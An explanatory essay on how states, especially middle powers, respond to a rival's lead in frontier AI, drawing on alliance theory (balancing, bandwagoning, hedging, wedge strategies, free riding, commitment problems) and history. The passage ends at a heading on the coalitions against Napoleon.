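# How States Respond Together or Separately to a Rival's Decisive Lead in a Key Technology

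## What are states choosing between when a rival takes the lead?

When one state moves far ahead in a technology that matters for security and wealth, the others must decide how to respond and whether to do so together or separately. Scholars of international relations have long studied this choice in relation to armies and alliances, and the American lead in artificial intelligence has raised it again. *Capability club*, a February 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the United States and China together hold around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and produced 73 cutting-edge AI models in 2024, compared with 13 from all other countries.

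A middle power, meaning a state with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China alone, could face the following choice. Its banks, ministries and cyber-defence agency all use AI models from one American company. With Washington's approval, the company privately offers the government early access to its next model if the government agrees to buy American hardware and soften its position on regulation. Four neighbouring states that depend on the same company ask the government to refuse and hold out with them for a single contract that covers all five and fixes the conditions under which access may end. The government would get the model next month if it signed, but holding out would leave it without the model for months, and a neighbour might sign in the meantime.

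The country is invented, but governments faced similar offers and appeals in 2026. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes how the American developer Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. In January, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had urged middle powers to work together so that stronger states could not crush them. In the example, the company and the American government together are the *leader*. The five states are *followers*, meaning states behind the leader whose security or income the lead affects.

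### What the leader controls

A *frontier model* is an AI model among the most capable at a given time. Companies train one by running an enormous number of calculations over text, code and other data until the model performs tasks well. They usually keep the finished model on servers they control and sell its use over the internet, so a foreign customer never holds a copy and the company can end the service at any time. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the *frontier premium*. The country in the example can refuse the deal and lose little if the premium is small, but a large premium makes refusal harmful, and not only economically. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*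 lists hacking critical infrastructure and writing recipes for bioweapons among the powers of the newest models.

The calculations run on *AI chips*, processors that perform vast numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Chips are the usual example of a *chokepoint*, a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and that is hard to replace. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had trouble replacing chips from the American firm Nvidia when it tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), those runs failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's mainly for inference, the running of a finished model.

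*Export controls* are laws that forbid firms to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without their government's permission. Governments can charge for that permission. In August 2025 the US government let Nvidia and AMD resume limited sales of certain chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In June 2026 it applied its export control powers to AI models and temporarily cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version.

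A company holds the lead in AI, but its home state decides who else may benefit from it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington chooses which allies may use the most cyber-capable models. Axios added, in a story republished by Ya Libnan as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), that the Commerce Department can withdraw access whenever it sees fit. Because a company cannot guarantee what its government may forbid next month, the follower needs a promise from both. This weakens the common advice, offered by the London think tank Chatham House, that countries negotiate partnerships with frontier companies and trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access.

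Although firms do not wage war, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives several reasons why a private firm's lead might still alarm other states. The American government can buy what American firms make, and has already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military awards with a ceiling of $200 million. It may also form closer ties with them later. Foreign governments may assume a close link even if none exists. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

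### The possible responses

The government in the example could decline the offer and spend the money at home, on data centres, researchers and a national model. *Balancing* means acting to offset the leader's power. It is called *internal balancing* when a state relies on its own build-up, and *external balancing* when it relies on allies, as it would if the five states built a model together. Great powers have mostly preferred internal balancing. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over two centuries great powers typically avoided alliances against one another but consistently armed and copied their rivals' military advances.

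Copying the leaders in frontier AI is expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and The Economist thinks a state-backed attempt to catch up with them is doomed. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow whose case Reed summarises, thinks a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That sum would address The Economist's objection about money, but not its objection that governments have a poor record with risky research.

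To *bandwagon* is to side with the stronger power, for safety or for gain. Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that states usually balance against whichever power threatens them most, and he treated bandwagoning as giving in to a threat. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, replied that states balance to avoid losses but bandwagon to obtain things they want, and need not feel threatened to do so. In AI, a government may plausibly side with Washington for either reason, because it fears being cut off from American AI or because it wants the productivity gains. The research group Forethought recommends a version of bandwagoning to liberal democracies with influence over AI. It says they should help the United States beat China and make sure that it rewards them with continued access to frontier AI and new technology, though it admits that securing the reward is the hard part.

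Signing the private deal would be *bilateral accommodation*, a separate bargain in which a follower accepts the lead in return for access, protection or other benefits. This is narrower than bandwagoning, because a government can bargain for access without taking the leader's side on anything else. Taking the leader's side also doesn't guarantee access. Axios noted that the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals, even as the White House restricted their use of frontier models. After a follower accommodates, the leader may use its dependence to coerce it. ECFR gives the example of Washington using its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. A leader may also make such offers, or threats, to keep followers from combining, which political scientists call a *wedge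 strategy*.

The government might instead stay quiet, let its neighbours hold out, and hope to share whatever terms they win. This is *buck-passing*, leaving the burden of resisting the leader to other states. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, contrasted it with the opposite mistake, in which allies drag one another into a fight. They argued that governments choose between the two based on whether they believe attack or defence has the advantage. Buck-passing is hard to tell from acceptance of the lead from outside, since the government does nothing in both cases.

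*Hedging* means keeping ties with more than one power to avoid depending on any of them. Kuik (2021), in *Getting hedging right*, describes it as insurance in which a state facing high uncertainty and high stakes avoids taking sides and pursues opposite measures towards the competing powers, so that it has a fallback position. Kuik and Rozman (2020), in *Introduction*, place it between balancing and bandwagoning, and Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, says that states that are not great powers usually hedge under uncertainty. South Korea's chip industry, for example, ties it to both the United States and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats the country's delays and ambiguity as rational, since siding decisively with either power would risk severe retaliation from the other.

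In the example, a hedger might sign for only one year, keep buying some Chinese technology, and build local data centres so it could switch to open-weight models. The Economist recommends the data centres as insurance against a sudden loss of computing power. Most countries can afford this, unlike the attempt to catch up.

The neighbours propose *collective bargaining*, in which the followers negotiate with the leader as one party and each refuses a separate deal. They want better terms from the leader and, unlike in external balancing, need not try to match it. Pooled capability still helps because it gives them an alternative if talks fail. An opinion piece, Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, describes a hypothetical bloc that answers restrictions on American models or chips by moving to open-weight models or to European designs based on RISC-V, an open standard for processors. Brookings'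 *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone but that together they can preserve some choice. How much choice depends on the frontier premium. A threat to switch is weak if everyone knows the substitute is far worse, and the premium is largest when followers most need the threat.

### How long the lead lasts, and what it allows

Suppose a follower is a year behind and improves as fast as the leader. In a year it will have what the leader has now, so by waiting it loses a year of use. It can reasonably buy what it needs, copy what it can and avoid a quarrel with the leader. An ordinary lead like this gives followers little reason to take on the burdens of a coalition.

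The calculation changes if being ahead makes the leader faster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how better AI speeds up work on still better AI and on other technologies, until laggards find it practically impossible to catch up for as long as the growth continues. A follower that was twelve months behind might then be eighteen months behind, and later thirty. While such a lead lasts, whatever the follower can offer or withhold may lose value every year. This gives the follower a reason to bargain early, but also a reason to sign a deal alone before the others do, which is one of the reasons coalitions fail.

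A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all others. Patell and Guest define it more strictly, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. For example, a state with nuclear weapons can destroy a great deal but may still be unable to dictate to another nuclear state.

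*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the case that AI could meet that standard, through new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's means of retaliation. Patell and Guest are doubtful. They consider these capabilities speculative and argue that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once for the leader to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. Their doubts seem well founded, but a rival may still consider preventive war if it expects the leader to gain such an advantage and use it to threaten the rival's survival.

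A state facing a rival's decisive lead would also have little reason to rely on the leader's promises. A *commitment problem* arises when a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it, and a decisive strategic advantage would give the leader that power in full. The problem would ease if the advantage looked temporary because, as Patell and Guest point out, an assurance would only have to hold until the others caught up.

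A middle power starts to worry much earlier, because the leader does not need to dominate the world to coerce a state whose economy runs on its models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, asked of a country that America cuts off from models and data centres, "Are your factories going to still run?" So a lead that poses no threat to China's nuclear deterrent may still let the leader extract concessions from the five states in the example.

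### Belfield's three answers

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance and catastrophic risk, describes a more extreme version of the follower's position. The follower has highly convincing evidence that a rival is more than 75% likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears that this will threaten its values or interests. Belfield calls this the *rival AI deployment problem* and considers acquiescence, an agreement before deployment, and the threat of coercion as possible responses.

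Acquiescence means accepting that the rival will deploy the system. It avoids a fight, but the rival may then take too few safety precautions, misuse the system or permanently entrench its values. Belfield expects this response from most states outside the great powers. Great powers seldom accept such a threat quietly, though he gives exceptions: the Soviet Union accepted its own end without a major war, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only America had the atomic bomb.

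An agreement would set when and how the rival may deploy its system. Belfield wants it to forbid deployment until the developer can prove that the system is aligned (that it pursues the goals its makers intend), and to specify the purposes the system may serve. To check compliance, the parties could build the system in a joint project modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory, or monitor each other's chips, data centres and researchers. Coercion could involve sanctions, sabotage or the threat of military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme faced all three, and the Stuxnet cyberattack only delayed it, despite destroying a significant share of its centrifuges.

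Belfield assumes that advanced AI arrives suddenly as one general system, that states control it, that some of them see a rival's deployment as a threat, and that they know how far the rival has got. He finds gradual progress more plausible than a sudden arrival, but chose the sharper case for clarity. Under gradual progress, followers face a new decision with each model and can learn from the last one. States today have only partial control, in that they can restrict what companies sell. When Belfield wrote, hardly any policymakers were worried about a rival's advanced AI, which is no longer true. The weakest assumption is still that states know how far a rival has got. The Soviet bomb came sooner than Washington expected, and in the late 1950s American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

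Belfield calls the agreement the least bad option mainly because great powers are unlikely to acquiesce and coercion could escalate into a catastrophe nobody intended. These are reasons to try for an agreement, but they do not show that one is possible, and he says it is unclear to him whether the commitment problem can be solved. He also allows for a mix of approaches, in which very careful threats bring a reluctant rival back to negotiations.

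He does not settle how many states are responding. He notes that an agreement could bind two leading states, the major states or all of them, and that a wide coalition might impose limited sanctions on the United States. Yet his problem has one actor and one rival, and the responses available to a middle power depend largely on how many partners it has. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast that great powers would use cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres to stop a rival's superintelligence project. A middle power could hardly attempt that alone. It can sign an access contract by itself, like the one in the example, but such a contract does not limit what the leader builds or deploys. A contract that limits the leader's power to cut off its customers would require the other four governments to refuse their own private offers, and the country must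 answer before it knows whether they will.

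## Why do states that fear the same leader fail to act together?

The five governments in the example depend on one American company, and all of them would gain from a contract that limited its power to cut them off. They may still fail to act together. A government may hope to benefit from the contract without contributing, wait for a neighbour to act first, prefer what the leader offers, or doubt that anyone will keep a promise. Solving one of these problems can make another worse.

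### Free riding on a shared benefit

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, asked why NATO's smaller members spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, although the Europeans lived much closer to the Soviet army. They thought national interest could explain the difference without American generosity. An alliance produces a *collective good*, meaning a benefit that its suppliers cannot feasibly withhold from others who share the goal, or can extend to one more state at little or no cost. Once NATO was defending Germany and France, defending Belgium as well cost almost nothing extra.

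Each ally pays the full cost of any forces it adds but receives only part of the benefit, so it stops adding them when the next unit is worth less to it than the unit costs. If *v*ᵢ is the value ally *i* places on the next unit and *c* is the cost, each contributing ally stops where *v*ᵢ = *c*. The allies as a group would do best to continue until *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ = *c*. Suppose ten allies each value another unit at 3 and it costs 10. The unit is worth 30 to the group, but no ally will buy it.

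Large allies also pay more than their share for defence. Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. On its own, Big Atlantis would buy ten units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy four. As allies, Big Atlantis's ten units already give Little Atlantis more than it wants, so Little Atlantis buys none. If Little Atlantis spends some of the money it saves on more defence, the imbalance shrinks but remains.

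They tested this on fourteen NATO members, ranking them by national product in 1964 and by the share of it that went to defence. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical order, and was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The United States spent 9.0 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal, the main exception, had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 percent. It was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, so its army served a purpose that its allies did not share.

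NATO's pipelines and supply depots provide a better test, because members had negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay. The correlation between national income and the share of income spent on these facilities was −0.54, so smaller members tended to pay proportionally more. Cost sharing probably explains only part of the reversal, since the facilities were in continental Europe and benefited their host countries. Still, the same allies behaved very differently when each had to pay part of the cost of every addition. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore recommended cost-sharing rules or a union of the smaller members, and expected little from moral appeals.

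In AI, free riding is a greater obstacle to limiting what the leader builds than to limiting how it treats its customers. If a coalition persuaded the leader to delay a dangerous model, states outside the coalition would be as safe as those inside it, whereas a contract that guarantees access can exclude states that don't sign. A coalition of followers would also lack a backer like NATO's richest member, which wanted the collective good and paid for most of it, because the richest state in AI is the one the others want to limit.

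### Buck-passing and delay

Buck-passing can mean that nobody supplies a shared benefit at all, whereas free riding leaves it in short supply. Christensen and Snyder point out that states pass the buck not only to save money but also because they may expect to gain strength relative to the states that exhaust themselves. Stalin said in 1925 that if war came, the Soviet Union would be the last to act, so that it could "throw the decisive weight into the scales". In 1938 he promised to help Czechoslovakia if France did too. France bordered Germany and would have had to fight in earnest, while neutral Poland would have kept most Soviet forces out of the battle.

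Christensen and Snyder argue that beliefs about attack and defence matter because they shape what a state expects of its allies. If attack looks easy, a state expects an ally to collapse unless help arrives at once. Russia invaded East Prussia in August 1914 before its army had fully mobilised because it feared France would fall, and it lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. If defence looks strong, a state expects others to hold out alone and the aggressor to emerge weakened. Leaders who remembered the trenches believed this in the late 1930s, and Hitler was able to take his victims one at a time, including Czechoslovakia, which had thirty-four divisions and a large arms industry.

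Leaders in both periods got the balance between attack and defence almost backwards, underestimating defence in 1914 and attack by 1939. The fall of France in 1940 astonished Stalin. Christensen and Snyder use these histories to show that their explanation is plausible, and two cases that differ in many other ways cannot establish much more than that.

A follower today might leave others to counter the leader if it believes that open-weight models will keep closing the gap, or that a larger follower can win concessions alone. The states that can best manage without an alliance may also be its least committed members. In 1914 Britain was protected by the Channel and a strong fleet, and it sent only about four divisions at first, leaving France and Russia to carry most of the burden until they neared collapse.

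Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, conclude from formal models that states are more likely to put off balancing than to pass the buck to another state, because balancing is a definite burden now, while the harm it would prevent is uncertain and lies in the future. They also find that uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities causes potential balancers more trouble than uncertainty about its intentions. A coalition trying to win over a reluctant government should therefore convince a buck-passer that its neighbours won't do the work for it, but give a government that is merely waiting evidence of how fast the leader is pulling ahead.

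### Rewards and wedges

Some followers may like what the leader offers. Schweller calls bandwagoning for gain "predatory buck-passing", because the bandwagoner rides free on another state's conquests and hopes to share the spoils. He also describes the *kingmaker*, a state that can decide which side wins and sells its support to the highest bidder. A follower whose departure would ruin the coalition is in this position, and the leader usually has more to spend than the other followers.

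The leader can also create divisions among its rivals. Crawford (2011) argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* that the most effective wedge strategies use *selective accommodation*, in which a state makes concessions to some potential opponents to isolate the rest. An expansionist state can use it to induce potential balancers to pass the buck, bandwagon or *hide*, which means doing nothing about a threat they recognise. Germany did this when it accommodated the Soviet Union in 1939. Britain tried a defensive version with Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy still entered the war on Germany's side in 1940.

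A wedge need not turn the target into an ally. *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* identifies British wedge strategy as a necessary cause of Spain's alignment in those years, when Franco's government stayed out of the war despite its ties to Germany. Crawford's questions for a would-be divider, published by the American research organisation CNA (2022), include whether neutralising the target would be enough. In our example it would be, because the leader needs a follower only to stop holding out, which should be easier than winning its support against the others.

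Crawford's list also includes whether the divider can outbid its adversary on what the target most wants, and whether it can deliver the reward alone and reasonably soon. An AI leader is well placed on both counts, since it can provide access next month while the followers are still negotiating their joint contract. The offer must also be believable, and according to *The Power to Divide* (Crawford, 2022), credible accommodation works best. Leaders with too little to offer may turn to threats. A study of American policy towards the Sino-Soviet alliance, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, finds that dividers usually prefer rewards but resort to coercion when they see a grave threat and lack the means to win the target over.

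### What it costs to split a coalition

An example with invented numbers shows how little a leader may have to give up to divide its followers. Three followers want a limit that is worth 10 to each of them. Each follower loses 4 by holding out, so it gains 6 overall if the limit succeeds and loses 4 if it fails. The leader would lose 20 under the limit, and the followers can win it only if all three hold out.

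The leader offers one follower slightly more than 6, and that follower does better by accepting. The limit then fails, and the leader has given up about 6 to avoid losing 20. The other two followers receive nothing and lose whatever they have already spent on holding out.

The leader can win in this way even when the limit would do more good than harm. Suppose the limit needs all four followers, and each would gain 6 from it after costs. Their combined gain of 24 is more than the 20 the leader would lose, but the leader can still block the limit by paying one follower just over 6, without compensating the other three.

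A coalition is harder to split when it has more members than it needs. If there are *n* followers and *k* of them must hold out, the leader has to remove *n* − *k* + 1, and it gains from splitting the coalition as long as (*n* − *k* + 1) × 6 is below 20. The table shows the result when three followers are enough to win the limit.

| Followers in the coalition | Followers the leader must buy | Approximate cost | Does splitting pay? |
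|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 18 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | No |

The table assumes that a follower benefits only if it holds out, as under a contract that covers only its signatories. Suppose instead that the limit protects everyone, as a delay to a dangerous model would. In a coalition of six, any one member can leave, save the 4 and still receive the full 10, so each would like to be among those who leave. If three leave, the remaining three are all indispensable, and the leader can break the coalition by paying one of them just over 6. If four leave, each expecting the others to stay, the limit fails without any payment.

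A coalition with more members than it needs is harder to split, but each member is also more tempted to leave the work to the others. Adding states helps only if they have a reason to stay once the limit looks safe. *Alliances in anarchic international systems* models conflict among many countries and reaches the compatible result that alliances among smaller states can be stable, but some groups strong enough to win cannot form one.

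### What followers expect of one another

A follower's price is 6 only if it thinks refusing would save the limit. If it expects another follower to accept the leader's offer, refusing would lose it 4 without saving the limit, so it would take almost any offer and would even pay a little to be released. Breaking the same coalition may therefore cost the leader about 6 if its members trust one another, and almost nothing if they do not.

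Economists have studied this problem in markets. In their 1991 article *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley considered a dominant seller who asks customers to sign contracts that forbid them to buy from a rival. The rival needs enough unsigned customers to cover the cost of entering the market. A customer who expects most of the others to sign doesn't expect the rival to enter, so they may sign in return for very little, even though all the customers would be better off if they all refused. Segal and Whinston showed in 2000 that the seller may succeed even if the customers can coordinate, by making attractive offers to some of them at the expense of the rest. The seller can lower the cost of excluding the rival further by approaching customers one after another.

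The six-member coalition in the table shows how much sequence can matter. Breaking it all at once would cost the leader 24. Suppose instead that the leader approaches the followers one by one, and that each answer is public and final. Near the end, four followers have yet to answer and the leader needs three of them. The next follower knows that if it refuses, the leader can still buy the other three for about 18, less than the 20 at stake. Its refusal would not save the limit, so it accepts a trivial sum. The followers after it reason in the same way.

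The first of the six followers can foresee this. If it refuses, the leader will need four of the remaining five. The leader can pay the next follower just over 6 and will then need three of the last four, which costs almost nothing. The first follower therefore cannot save the limit by refusing either, so it too accepts a trivial sum. By approaching the followers one at a time, the leader can break for very little a coalition that was too expensive to break all at once.

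This extreme case arises only if every government reasons several steps ahead, believes that the leader will keep paying, and has only one chance to answer. Real governments can refuse an offer and reconsider later. But the direction of the effect is plausible, which suggests that a leader will prefer to negotiate with followers separately and announce each deal as it is signed.

Talking can solve only part of the problem in the example. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 study of why states fight when a bargain would leave both sides better off, Fearon discusses the *stag hunt*, a situation in which each party wants to cooperate provided that the others do. He finds it far-fetched that a small number of states would fail to reach the good outcome if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk to one another. This reasonably applies to five governments in regular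 contact, and it is a reason to worry less about expectations. But a follower offered 7 does better by taking it even if it is certain that the others will hold out. Once its neighbours know that such offers exist, they also have reason to doubt its assurances.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The followers could promise one another to refuse private deals, but no court can hold them to it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of the first betrayal may be dead and unable to retaliate.

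Fearon used the comparison to explain how an advantage in striking first can rule out peace. Let *p*f be state A's chance of winning if it attacks first, *p*s its chance if B does, and *c*A and *c*B each side's losses from fighting, as shares of whatever they dispute. A will keep to a bargain that gives it more than *p*f − *c*A, and B will keep to one that gives A less than *p*s + *c*B. If each side's losses are 0.15 and A's chances are 0.6 and 0.4, any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 will last. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.3, A insists on at least 0.55 but B concedes no more than 0.45, so no bargain can last. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are seldom this large and more often narrow the range of possible bargains, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

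While a rival's lead is ordinary, the states behind it can deter one another from betrayal. A government that betrays its neighbours will need their cooperation again, on trade if not on AI, and they can punish it then. Once the lead becomes decisive, the betrayed states may have no later chance to retaliate effectively.

Powell (2006) finds that a large, rapid shift in power underlies several kinds of commitment problem. One kind arises when states bargain over something that will itself affect their future bargaining power, as they did over Czechoslovakia at Munich. An access deal can also shift future bargaining power. If a follower softens its regulation and moves its ministries onto the leader's models, it will have less to offer and more to lose when the contract comes up for renewal. The leader will also have less reason to be generous, because it will no longer face the threat of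 a coalition that its earlier terms were meant to prevent.

In the example, distrust of the leader makes the coalition easier to split, even though the follower also distrusts the leader's private offer. Suppose a follower thinks there is an even chance that the leader will keep any promise, whether to the group or to one state. The limit is now worth only 5, and holding out yields an expected gain of 1. A private promise of just over 2 is enough to beat that, compared with 6 under full trust. A smaller promise is enough because the follower bears the losses from holding out immediately, while the benefit comes later and only if the leader keeps its promise.

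The result changes if followers can punish a broken promise together but not alone. If they think the leader is 80 percent likely to honour a joint agreement and 50 percent likely to honour a private one, holding out for the joint agreement yields an expected gain of 4, and a private promise has to exceed 8 to be worth more. The coalition therefore has to stay together after the leader signs, and its members have to believe in advance that it will.

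Savic and Shirkey argue that commitment problems cause all balancing. If a rising state could bind itself never to use its new power against others, they would strike a bargain with it instead of opposing it. In their example, China could not irrevocably renounce its claims in the South China Sea, because it could revive them later from a stronger position. They add that aggressors often seek agreements to isolate their opponents and defeat them one at a time. Distrust of the leader therefore makes followers want a coalition, though it can also make the coalition easier to break. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* extends this reasoning, arguing that the approach of superintelligence in one state would create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

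### Conditions for successful collective bargaining

A coalition has a better chance if it depends on few indispensable members. Suppose the leader offers each follower enough to leave that the follower should refuse only if it thinks there is more than an even chance that enough of the others will hold out. If the coalition needs all three of its members, each of the other two must be more than about 71 percent likely to hold out, assuming they decide independently. If it needs all ten, each of the other nine must be more than about 93 percent likely to do so. The best coalition has a few necessary states and some spare ones that have their own reasons to stay.

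The members also need a shared view of the threat, because an average can hide a weak member. If the limit is worth 20, 6 and 4 to three followers, the average is still 10, but the third loses as much by holding out as it gains from the limit. The leader can then buy it off for very little. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that the most worried member of an alliance ends up paying an outsized share of the cost, so differences in fear also lead to disputes over money.

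*Side payments*, meaning transfers between the followers, can correct some of this. If the first follower gives 4 to the second and 6 to the third, each of them gains 6 from the limit, and the leader must now offer just over 6 to buy off any one of them. Side payments cannot raise this minimum further, because they only redistribute the total gain of 18. They work best between states with unequal stakes. They could also take forms other than money, such as a follower with large data centres sharing them with one that has none.

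A penalty for leaving raises the amount the leader must pay a member to leave. If a departing member loses a deposit of 5, the leader has to offer it just over 11. To split a four-member coalition that needs three members, the leader must pay two of them about 22 in total, which is more than it would lose from the limit. Without a spare member, the penalty would have to be at least 14 to deter the leader, and governments are less likely to accept that. Denying the benefit to members who leave also works as a penalty. Where the limit protects everyone, nobody can be denied the benefit, but a fine above 4 would remove the temptation to leave and avoid the losses from holding out. The fine alone would not defeat a large offer from the leader.

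Followers can commit more safely if they all sign on the same day, because the leader then cannot use one signature to frighten the next government. Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them. A coalition could work the same way, with each follower promising to hold out once enough others had made the same promise. A government that signed would then lose nothing if the coalition failed to form, so doubts about the others would be less of a reason not to sign.

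The leader can weaken the coalition by stalling. If talks last twice as long and each follower's loss from holding out rises from 4 to 8, its net gain falls from 6 to 2, and so does the amount the leader must offer it to leave the coalition. The followers need to reach agreement before the lead becomes irreversible, because after that they would have little left to withhold.

A distant danger gives governments a reason to put off action. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in all-out war or extreme insecurity, allies need not cut their own efforts as others do more. Britain, for example, maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength kept growing. Fear can therefore overcome free riding, but in AI the evidence that would frighten governments enough may arrive only when the leader is already too far ahead. The best time to act together would be when the danger is clear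 and the followers still have something the leader needs.

### What the models leave out

The models treat each state as one decision-maker with one set of preferences, an assumption disputed by several critics whom Schweller reviews. Deborah Larson argued that a weak government may side with a powerful state to gain economic help and undermine its rivals at home. Steven David similarly argued that leaders in the developing world may appease a foreign adversary to deal with a more dangerous enemy, often a domestic one. Robert Kaufman argued that democratic politics delays and weakens balancing. Walt replied that his theory already predicted that weak states would bandwagon, and that the democracies responded vigorously to Hitler after March 1939.

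These disputes matter for the figure of 10 in the example because that gain isn't broken down by who within a country receives it. A limit on the leader might benefit the public in ten years, while banks and ministries would feel the loss of a model within weeks. A government facing an election could therefore accept an offer well below 6.

Existing alliances also change what states stand to gain or lose. Several likely members of an AI coalition depend on the United States for military protection, so they could lose much more than access to models in a quarrel over them. The leader could link protection to the quarrel without making an explicit threat. But the leader also depends on its allies. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that a large ally cannot easily threaten to abandon a small one, because losing the small ally would strengthen their common enemy. Crawford suggests that a state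 trying to divide a coalition ask, among other things, whether its own allies agree on whom to accommodate and how. A private deal that pleases one ally may anger another that got worse terms.

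## How often have states allied against the strongest power?

Given so many obstacles to joint action, coalitions against a leader should be rare, but balance-of-power theory, one of the oldest ideas in international relations, predicts that they should be common. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the best-known modern version, argues that states resist any state that threatens to become a *hegemon*, meaning one that dominates the rest, because no authority stands above them to protect them. The historical evidence supports this prediction fairly well for coalitions against European states with great armies, and much less well for other cases.

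### Armies and navies

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied great-power coalitions over the last five centuries. They treated Europe and the wider maritime world as separate systems because a state could lead in one and not in the other. Leadership in Europe depended on armies, while leadership at sea depended on navies and the trade that paid for them. The Netherlands led at sea in the seventeenth century, Britain led in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States leads today. They then asked whether other great powers allied against the leader more often as power became more concentrated.

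In Europe, states often allied against a power that tried to dominate the continent. They allied against the leading sea power much less often, and the more concentrated power at sea was, the fewer and smaller these coalitions were. Balance-of-power theory is usually taken to predict the opposite. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) reported that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against the strongest land power when it was further from hegemony.

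Their explanation, which the American Power blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reprints at length, is that armies threaten other great powers more than navies do. An army can cross a frontier, occupy territory, remove a government and impose a new political system. A navy can do little of this to another great power, and a naval power mainly wants to protect its trade and wants foreign customers more than territory. Other states may resent the terms on which they trade, but they fear invasion far more. Norman Angell argued in 1915 that the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism" because only militarism encroached on social and political freedom.

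States can also gain from allying with the leading sea power. It usually has the leading economy, so its allies benefit from trade, and it can support them against a dangerous neighbour or share the spoils of a war it seems likely to win. Other sea powers have the most reason to resist it, since maritime powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers.

The pattern at sea may have another cause. Britain usually opposed whichever state came closest to dominating the Continent, so governments that feared Louis XIV or Napoleon could use British ships and money. Great powers may have tolerated the leading navy because navies are fairly harmless, or because a dangerous army was closer. The two explanations are hard to separate because Europe was seldom without a strong land power for long.

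### Balances outside Europe

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain European history, so European history cannot show that it holds elsewhere. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) therefore collects eight case studies from other places and periods. They range from the Assyrian empire between 900 and 600 BCE to East Asia between 1300 and 1900, and include Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China and the Americas.

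The editors tested the claims that a threat of hegemony usually provokes balancing and that power therefore usually stays divided among several states. They concluded that much of the conventional wisdom fails outside Europe. In ancient China, for example, rival states competed for centuries until one of them, Qin, conquered all the others in 221 BCE. The editors had only eight cases, but they also compared their claims with a larger dataset covering most of known international history.

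*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva by a reviewer of four books on the subject, similarly argues that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory but may be consistent with a weak one. In the weak version, states try to balance, but their efforts need not produce a balance.

Historians' counts also depend on whether they measure the effort to balance or its result. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi imagines a state that arms enough to match a rising rival while three others do nothing. Many scholars would say that balancing failed, because most states did not take part, while others would say that it worked, because one state restored a rough equality. In AI, China might similarly offset the American lead by itself, which would create a balance without bringing the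 five governments in the example any closer to a joint contract.

### The coalitions against Napoleon

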